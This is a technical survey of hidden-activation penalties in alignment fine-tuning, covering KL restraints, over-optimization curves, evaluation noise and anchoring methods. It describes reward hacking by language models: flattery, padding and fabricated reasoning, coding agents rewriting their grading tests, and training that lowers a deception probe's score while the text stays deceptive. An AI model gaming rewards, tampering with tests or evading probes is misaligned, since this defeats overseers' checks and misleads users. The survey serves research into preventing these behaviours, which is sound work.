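# Regularizing Hidden Activations During Alignment Fine-Tuning: Methods and Measured Benefits

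## What these penalties act on and how they enter training

Representation-level regularization constrains a neural network during training by penalizing properties of its hidden activations, the vectors that the network computes between input and output. In large language models, it is used during alignment fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant whose answers people prefer. The usual penalty at that stage is on changes in the model's output probabilities for words, while representation-level methods penalize the activations from which those probabilities are computed. Both kinds of penalty are used because alignment fine-tuning optimizes an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and training hard enough on such a measure produces bad answers with high scores.

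### Hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) describes the standard design as a decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers that each combine information from the tokens so far and together generate text one token at a time. After layer $\ell$, the network holds a vector $h_t^{\ell}$ of $d$ numbers for every token position $t$, with $d$ usually in the thousands. This vector is called the hidden state, activation, or representation. A final matrix converts the top layer's hidden state into one number per vocabulary entry, and a normalizing step turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

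Hidden states contain much information that the next token does not reveal. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models track properties such as the harmfulness of a query, sometimes even when they cannot describe the concept accurately. A probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, can often recover these properties. Penalizing activations is appealing because the penalty can target a property that token probabilities express only indirectly.

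### From demonstrations to preferences

Alignment fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to give higher probability to good answers to a set of prompts. According to Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this stage teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. Developers commonly keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, against which they measure change during later training.

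People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In the default construction that Lambert gives, a small linear layer sits on top of a language model, takes the final hidden state of the last token, and returns one number $r_\phi(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

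where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the reward model's weights, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Because the score is a linear function of a single hidden state, whatever varies along the linear layer's direction counts towards the reward, be it accuracy or mere length. Most reward models, Lambert observes, have no regularization beyond this loss.

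Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same probability under the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own answers. It equals zero when the two models agree exactly and grows when the policy favours text that is improbable under the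 reference. The subtracted term is the output KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate this penalty from the difference in log-probability at each sampled token, whereas the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the answer.

Sampling a token is not differentiable, so gradients cannot flow from the reward through the text to the policy. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers, score them, and move the weights along $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an answer scored than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected score with an additional network and limits each update by clipping the ratio of new to old token probabilities to a narrow band around 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does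 not use the additional network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while standard GRPO adds it to the loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with the sampling. Its starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution,

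$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply, which is $\beta$ times the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. What remains is a loss on the policy:

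$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over a fixed dataset of preference pairs, and $\beta$ still sets the strength of the KL restraint, but only implicitly. Lambert warns that, because the loss depends on the gap between the two answers, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer's falls more, and may shift probability to responses outside the dataset.

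### Reward hacking and the usual restraint

A reward model is a proxy for what developers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $\tilde r$ for the proxy and $r^\star$ for the true objective, which nobody can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability towards answers that maximize $\tilde r$ while degrading $r^\star$. Chat models commonly do this through padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning, and coding agents sometimes rewrite the tests that grade them. Early in training, a high proxy score correlates with quality. Strong optimization then leads the policy to produce kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

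Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy reward, the score being optimized, keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model has really improved at the proxy, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model for optimization and another for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test model. Studies of this kind use the term "gold reward" for a more trusted score that serves only for evaluation.

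The output KL penalty addresses the problem by keeping the policy close to text on which the reward model is still reliable. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that, at the extreme, it stops the policy from degenerating into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. It is also simple, since it needs only log-probabilities from one frozen model. There is some evidence that KL divergence from the initial model also tracks forgetting. Lambert reports a 2026 result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which this divergence, measured only on the new task, correlated with forgetting of older tasks with an $R^2$ of 0.96. As of 2026 the penalty is the most popular restraint in RLHF, but it is switched off in many training runs for reasoning, where a program checks the answer instead of a learned reward model.

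The main complaint about the KL penalty is that distance between token distributions is a coarse proxy for similarity of behaviour. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, noting that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean nearly the same thing but are far apart as token sequences, while "Hit there" is close to "Hi there" but means something else. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes the related argument that a token-level penalty leaves the policy too little room to improve. These are reasons to try alternatives, but they are not yet evidence that penalizing hidden states works better. Lambert remarks that restraints other than the KL penalty have tended to appear in one model generation and vanish in the next, which should lower expectations for any new method.

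### The general form

Most representation-level regularizers fit one template, loss = task loss + λ·Ω(h):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(h).$$

The task loss can be the SFT loss, the reward model's loss, the DPO loss, or the negative of the RLHF objective. $\Omega$ maps hidden states $h$ to a single number, larger when they are less acceptable, and $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts. With $\lambda=0$ ordinary training returns. A very large $\lambda$ can leave the model unable to learn the task. A simple choice of $\Omega$ is the average squared distance between the hidden states of the trained model and those of a frozen one on the same $T$ tokens:

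$$\Omega(h)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{\ell}(\theta)-h_t^{\ell}(\text{ref})\big\|^2.$$

The template does not specify the layer $\ell$, which tokens to include, or whether to compare individual vectors or distributions of vectors. The ANCHOR method in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for instance, applies the penalty only to response tokens, while Jiang and colleagues compare distributions at the final layer. The relation to the output penalty also depends on the layer. If two models have the same output matrix and the same top-layer hidden states on some text, they also assign the same token probabilities there. In lower layers, quite different hidden states can lead to the same output, so a penalty there may discourage changes that the KL term would not penalize.

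### Three choices that sort the methods

The penalty $\Omega$ can act on the hidden states of the reward model or the policy. Penalizing the reward model's hidden states is meant to improve the proxy reward, while a penalty on the policy's hidden states leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how optimization can exploit it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* similarly divides earlier work into robust reward modelling and constraints on policy updates, but its own method combines the two. The reward model learns a compressed internal space, and distances in that space are then used to constrain the policy.

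Penalties also differ in what they compare hidden states with. Methods such as ANCHOR use the hidden states of a reference model, which preserves what the reference had, including its faults. Others use a statistical target, such as features uncorrelated with one another or with answer length, activations of modest size, or variation spread over many dimensions. These targets need no reference network, but they may have little to do with human preferences. A more targeted option is a named direction, a vector in activation space along which some trait varies, though the penalty's usefulness depends on how well the direction captures that trait. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a direction for shortcut-taking in a coding environment where models can rewrite their tests.

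The remaining choice is how the penalty gets into training:

- A loss term sends a gradient through the activations into the weights.
- A reward deduction computes the same sort of number, treats it as a constant, and subtracts it from the score of a sampled answer (or shrinks the answer's advantage).
- An edit to the forward pass changes the hidden state itself while training runs, for example by removing its component along a unit vector $v$: $h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v$. The task loss then no longer depends on that component at that layer, so training has no incentive to build it up there. Developers can drop the edit afterwards.

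### Why the route matters

Suppose that $\Omega$ depends on the policy's weights in two ways, through the hidden states and through the text that the policy happens to sample. The gradient of its average then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\Omega]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\Omega\big]}_{\text{through activations}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\Omega\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]}_{\text{through sampled text}}.$$

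*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives this identity for estimates of the KL penalty, and it also holds for a differentiable penalty on hidden states. Adding the penalty to the loss supplies only the part of the gradient that passes through the activations, which changes the vectors while holding the text fixed. Subtracting the penalty from the reward supplies only the part that passes through the sampled text, which makes answers with a high $\Omega$ less probable. In DPO and reward-model training, the text comes from a fixed dataset, so the part through the activations is the penalty's whole gradient.

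Shah and colleagues tested the effect of placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the KL penalty in different positions. When the plain log-ratio estimate was subtracted from the reward, the gradient was correct and training was stable. When it was added to the loss instead, its gradient averaged to zero, so it did not restrain the model on average, and training became unstable at two of four penalty strengths for Qwen and three of four for Llama. A lower-variance estimate was stable in the loss but prone to collapse in the reward. The zero average gradient is specific to log-probabilities, and penalties on hidden states do not necessarily have this problem. But a paper that reports "adding a penalty" without saying where omits a detail that can determine the result.

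Penalties on named directions have a further problem when they enter training as a gradient through the activations. If $\Omega$ is a deception probe, the gradient can lower the probe's score by moving the hidden state off the probe's direction while the text stays as deceptive as before. A reward deduction has no such direct path, because it works by changing which answers training reinforces. But training can still favour weights that happen to produce low scores for the wrong reason when the probe reads the policy's own hidden states, as the shortcut score in *From Rebound to Remedy* does.

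If the probe reads a frozen model's activations on the policy's text, the reward depends only on the text, and the policy cannot raise it by shifting the activations under the probe. Prasad and colleagues compute their probe rewards this way, using the base model, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does the same when training a model to write practice problems of useful difficulty. The policy can still learn to write text that overfits the probe. On code puzzles for a small solver, the share of useful problems, checked by running the solver, rose from about 10% to 20%, but the share on the most common topic rose from 32% to 74%. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced the most common topic's share only to 69%, and the useful share fell to 17%.

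Many methods use a loss term despite the risk because it gives a signal for every penalized token and every dimension of the hidden state, whereas a reward deduction is often one noisy number per answer.

### Neighbouring techniques

Weight penalties, such as weight decay or a penalty on distance from the original weights, apply in the same way to every input, whereas $\Omega(h)$ depends on the text passing through the network. A small change in weights can change the hidden states a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Gradient regularization has the same aim but penalizes the size of the training gradient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that the reward model stays accurate in flatter regions of the optimization landscape.

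Steering at inference time uses some of the same vectors as the penalties on named directions. An operator adds or removes a direction in the hidden state of a trained model without changing the weights, so the effect ends when the operator stops. An edit during training may use the same arithmetic, but the weights adapt to it, and the adaptation remains after the edit is removed.

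## How a benefit is measured and how large a difference must be

Studies of representation-level regularizers mostly report one of five results: a gold reward that stays high for longer, a higher win rate as scored by a judge, a more accurate reward model, fewer exploits of a known loophole, or fewer harmful answers to questions unrelated to training. A gain on one of these does not imply a gain on another, and a gain of two or three points can easily be noise.

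### Gold reward curves

Human labels cost too much to serve as the gold reward throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

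Gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ (here unrelated to the KL coefficient) sets how fast exploitation of the proxy eats into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with height $\beta d^*$. A penalty that makes the proxy harder to exploit should lower $\beta$, which moves the peak later and, whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, higher. A penalty that merely slows the policy down leaves the curve where it was and stops at an earlier point on it. The output KL penalty behaved in the second way. At a given distance from the initial policy, gold reward was about the same with the penalty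 as without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

However, KL divergence is a poor horizontal axis for comparing different kinds of method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, and a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A hidden-state penalty alters which policy changes add little to the training loss, so two policies at equal KL may have undergone different amounts of optimization. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids some of this problem, and reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike on that plot.

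The amount of preference data also has to match. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. The bound holds however one fits the proxy, so in this model no regularizer can get around a shortage of data. Real reward models can do better than the assumptions allow, because they generalize from one answer to similar ones. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best gold reward did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though plain $\log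 M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

A gold score is itself a model's output. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want, and that errors may be correlated across reward models, in which case the gold score would not reveal some of the proxy's mistakes. The choice of gold model can also affect the result. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer. A benefit that holds under two unrelated gold models is therefore considerably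 stronger evidence than a larger benefit under a single model.

### Judged win rates

AlpacaEval 2 is a common benchmark for chat models. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by construction. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

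The length-controlled version corrects for this with a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

$$q=\text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}}/s\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in answer length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same verbosity prompts moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction covers only length, so a model can still raise its win rate with lists or other formatting that the judge favors.

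The corrected score ranks whole models well. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that the correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. But those models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation is little evidence that the score can reliably rank two versions of one model a few points apart, which is the comparison most regularization papers make. Lambert observes that preference training often produces large gains on AlpacaEval without proportional gains on Arena, and that many small models with impressive scores did not perform as well in use. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those with the best judged chat scores.

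### Reward-model accuracy

Papers that regularize the reward model usually report how often it picks the better answer on data unlike its training set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. On most of the test, the reward model must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, scores on the test correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling.

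The benchmark predicted the results of policy training much less well than those of best-of-16 sampling. When 17 reward models were used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the lowest-scoring ones gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models improved the policy little because they came from a different model lineage. The gap between the two uses makes sense because best-of-16 sampling only chooses among answers that the initial model already produces, whereas PPO can move the policy toward text that the benchmark never covered. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise argues that accuracy can mislead when benchmark answers differ from those that the policy writes.

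A reward model's accuracy can badly fail to predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a rationale before choosing. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, and each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The reward model used in the run that collapsed had more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason (59% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, against 40% for the other). With only two reward models, this explanation is tentative. The experiment still shows that better accuracy on unfamiliar data is a reason to run the policy training, not a substitute for it.

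### Known loopholes and unrelated questions

Reward hacking is easiest to count when the experimenter has planted the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* supplies two such environments for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. In the other, a medical conversation, it earns part of its reward by flattering the user. The hack rate is the share of answers that use the loophole. The experimenter can also remove the loophole and train a comparison model, which shows how well the model can perform without cheating. The weakness of this method is that the experimenter already knows what to look for, and a penalty on a direction that encodes test-tampering may have no effect on a loophole that nobody has noticed.

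To measure emergent misalignment, researchers ask the model open questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data and calculate the share of answers that a judge model labels harmful. This share indicates how far the damage has spread, but it can also be low when a model is so damaged that it writes gibberish, so the judge has to check coherence too. Estimating a low rate requires a large sample. If none of 100 independent answers is harmful, the true rate could still be about 3%. Repeated answers to the same few questions are not independent, so 100 answers to each of eight questions may provide little more information about new questions than eight observations would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for this clustering, which roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

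### A sampling-error calculation

Suppose a model wins on 28% of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{805}}\approx0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Two independent scores of about this size differ by chance with a standard error of $\sqrt2\times1.6\approx2.2$ points, so a difference has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The win-or-loss formula is somewhat conservative here, since the judge returns probabilities and fractional scores vary less.

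Both models answer the same prompts, though, and tend to do worse on the same ones. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. When the two standard errors are equal and the models' scores correlate at $\rho$ across prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho=0.5$, it falls back to 1.6 points and the threshold falls to 3.1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found over many pairs of models that the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, so 1.6 is a reasonable guess when a paper does not report the paired error.

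Sampling several answers per prompt narrows the error further, because part of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. Lambert gives a standard deviation of 1.24 points between repeated runs of one model on AlpacaEval 3. This figure includes only the noise from the model's randomness, because rerunning the same prompts does not measure the noise from the choice of prompts. Published error bars often omit some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The same paper uses a null test as a safeguard, comparing two samples from a single model. If the analysis finds a difference between them, its error bars are too narrow.

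All of this concerns two finished models, while a paper on a regularizer makes a claim about a training method. Training twice with different random seeds gives two different models. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\tau$, and each method gets $k$ runs, then approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{method}}^2=\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2+\frac{2\tau^2}{k}.$$

If $\tau=1.5$ points, for example, using one run per method raises the standard error from 1.6 to about 2.6 points and the threshold to 5.2. With five runs per method, the standard error falls to about 1.8. Even if the method does nothing, the best of five runs beats the average by about 1.2 standard deviations, or 1.7 points here. Lambert recommends running several seeds and keeping the best model when the aim is a strong release, but a comparison that does this is fair only if the baseline gets as many runs.

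### Controls for a convincing study

A difference larger than the noise can still have a dull explanation, such as slower training or a badly tuned baseline. Six controls rule out the most likely ones:

- An output KL baseline, tuned over its strength. If the authors tuned $\lambda$ for their own penalty and left $\beta$ at a default, they compared tuning effort as much as methods. The best evidence is a curve for each method across a range of strengths.
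- A random direction or subspace of equal size, for penalties on named directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so "equal size" should mean an equal disturbance to the hidden state, and an equal number of dimensions is not enough. If the random version works as well, the effect came from general damping.
- Several seeds for every method, with the spread reported.
- A judge that did not help define the failure. Otherwise a method can succeed by matching that judge's errors. In the *R-Align* study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also judged whether other models' rationales agreed with them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro itself, it had the lowest rate of bad reasons on all three benchmarks. They did check its judgments against human annotators, but its own score is hard to interpret.
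- A check that the model still learns the intended task. A policy that learns nothing has a hack rate of zero.
- Training past the usual stopping point. Before gold reward peaks, a useful penalty may look worthless or slightly harmful. If training stops soon after the unregularized run has peaked, a penalty that only delays the decline looks like one that prevents it.

### Model scale

Most of this literature uses open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, because the experiments require access to weights and activations and enough compute for repeated runs. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to much larger models. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also expected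 their models to be too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, as stronger models might.

Public accounts of prominent models reveal little about how much laboratories use hidden-state penalties. Lambert describes restraints such as extra training on pretraining text in OpenAI's InstructGPT and a margin term in the reward-model loss of Meta's Llama 2, both of which act on token probabilities or reward scores. Companies keep much of their training practice private, so these accounts are weak evidence about what the largest models use.

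## Keeping the policy's hidden states close to a reference model

The simplest way to use a reference model's hidden states is to penalize the squared distance from them. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed this for image classifiers under the name LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". They wanted a model to learn a new dataset without losing its grasp of others. Their loss is

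$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDIFS}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi_{\theta}(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the training images, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. The vector $\Phi(x)$ joins the activations of several layers end to end. Matching only the last layer did little against forgetting.

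The main experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned it on one dataset at a time and measured forgetting on the others by training a linear classifier on the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on satellite photographs reduced accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 3.8 points. A penalty on the distance between old and new weights cut this loss to 0.9 points. With LDIFS, accuracy on the other datasets rose by 1.3 points, while accuracy on the satellite photographs fell from 98.9% to 98.2%. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers reduced accuracy on the other datasets by 8.7 points with no penalty, 2.1 with the weight penalty and 0.3 with LDIFS. LDIFS led to the least forgetting for eight of the ten fine-tuning datasets. The weights changed more with LDIFS than with the weight penalty, but the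 features changed less. The features also stayed close to the original ones on datasets that weren't used to compute the LDIFS penalty.

This is good evidence that LDIFS limits forgetting in image models. It provides little evidence about reward hacking, because the labels in those experiments were correct and there was no flawed reward to exploit.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied the penalty to language models by joining the hidden states of every fifth layer at all token positions, but the penalty failed to prevent emergent misalignment. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applied a similar penalty to a model that controls robots, matching the hidden states of image and text tokens at every layer. The robot version averages over layers,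 tokens and dimensions, whereas Kaczér and colleagues' formula is a sum. For 8 layers of 4,096 dimensions and a 500-token answer, the sum is about 16 million times the average, so a value of $\lambda$ from one paper doesn't carry over to another.

### Why a KL divergence on hidden states is difficult

The output KL penalty is easy to compute because the model assigns an explicit probability to every token in its vocabulary, but it assigns none to hidden states. For a given text, the policy and the reference model each compute a single vector. If the two vectors differ, the KL divergence between the corresponding point distributions is infinite. Over many texts the vectors do form a distribution, but its density has no known formula, and a batch of samples is far too small to estimate a density in thousands of dimensions.

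One way round this is to assume that the distributions are Gaussian. Take means $\mu_p,\mu_q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_p,\Sigma_q$ in $d$ dimensions. Write $g=\mu_p-\mu_q$ for the gap between the means and $M=\Sigma_q^{-1}\Sigma_p$ for the ratio of the covariances. The divergence then has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\big[\,g^\top\Sigma_q^{-1}g+\mathrm{tr}\,M-\log\det M-d\,\big].$$

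If both covariances equal $\sigma^2I$, meaning the spread is the same in every direction, the KL divergence reduces to $\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2/2\sigma^2$, as *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) shows. The LDIFS penalty is therefore a KL divergence between hidden states blurred by a fixed amount of noise, and choosing $\lambda$ is equivalent to choosing that amount. If the two models share some other covariance $\Sigma$, the KL divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where states normally vary little. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a distance of this type, but in the reward model's compressed space.

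Fitting Gaussians to whole batches of hidden states is harder, because a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries and has no inverse unless the batch holds more than 4,096 independent vectors. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) avoids estimating this matrix. Its network outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance for each input, and the average of these Gaussians over a batch approximates the full distribution. The estimate is biased for small batches and becomes exact only as they grow. A language model's hidden state for each token is a single vector, so using this method would require adding noise to the hidden states or changing the architecture.

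The other way round is to train a classifier. A discriminator $D$ receives a hidden state and estimates the probability that it came from the reference model. Write $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ for the distributions of the reference model's and the policy's states. The best possible discriminator is $D^*(h)=p_{\text{ref}}(h)/(p_{\text{ref}}(h)+p_\theta(h))$, and its score gives a divergence exactly:

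$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\log4+\sup_D\Big[\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\log D(h)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_\theta}\log(1-D(h))\Big].$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. If the distributions are identical, the best discriminator always outputs ½, the bracket equals $-\log4$, and the divergence is zero. If they do not overlap, the bracket reaches zero and the JSD takes its maximum of $\log2$. The formula can be estimated from samples without knowing the density. In practice, the discriminator is a network with limited size and training, and an imperfect discriminator underestimates the divergence.

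LDIFS compares the two models' states on the same text, while a discriminator compares the overall set of states from each model. If the policy's states for two texts were swapped, the squared distance could be large, but the set would be unchanged, so a discriminator given only the states could not detect the swap.

### Hidden distance against output KL

A small example shows how much hidden distance and output KL can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the final hidden state is $h=(h_1,h_2)$, and the output matrix maps it to the logits $(10h_1,-10h_1)$, the raw scores that softmax converts to probabilities. At $h=(0.1,0)$, the logits are $(1,-1)$ and the first token has probability 0.88.

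| Change to $h$ | Squared distance | First token's probability | Output KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $(0,3)$ | 9 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0 |
| Add $(-0.2,0)$ | 0.04 | 0.88 → 0.12 | about 1.5 |

The squared distance is 225 times larger for the change that does nothing to the output than for the one that reverses the model's preference. For small changes $\delta$ in general,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W\,\delta,$$

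where $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ the vector of token probabilities. Output KL thus weights each direction by its effect on tokens that have a real chance of appearing, and plain squared distance weights all directions equally. Few directions in a real model are perfectly invisible, because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, but many mostly move tokens that are improbable anyway.

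Hidden-state drift that leaves the next-token prediction unchanged can still matter in the lower layers. Later layers may use a direction that has no effect through the output matrix, and attention carries information from one position to tokens far ahead. A change at position 50 can therefore leave the next token alone and alter the one at position 300. An output KL penalty would detect that if the training text reaches position 300, but it would miss a change that matters only for other kinds of prompt. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a mild example, in which an output KL penalty preserved a fine-tuned model's task accuracy but masked changes in its internal attention. The argument is much weaker at the final layer, since only the output matrix uses that layer's vector in a standard transformer.

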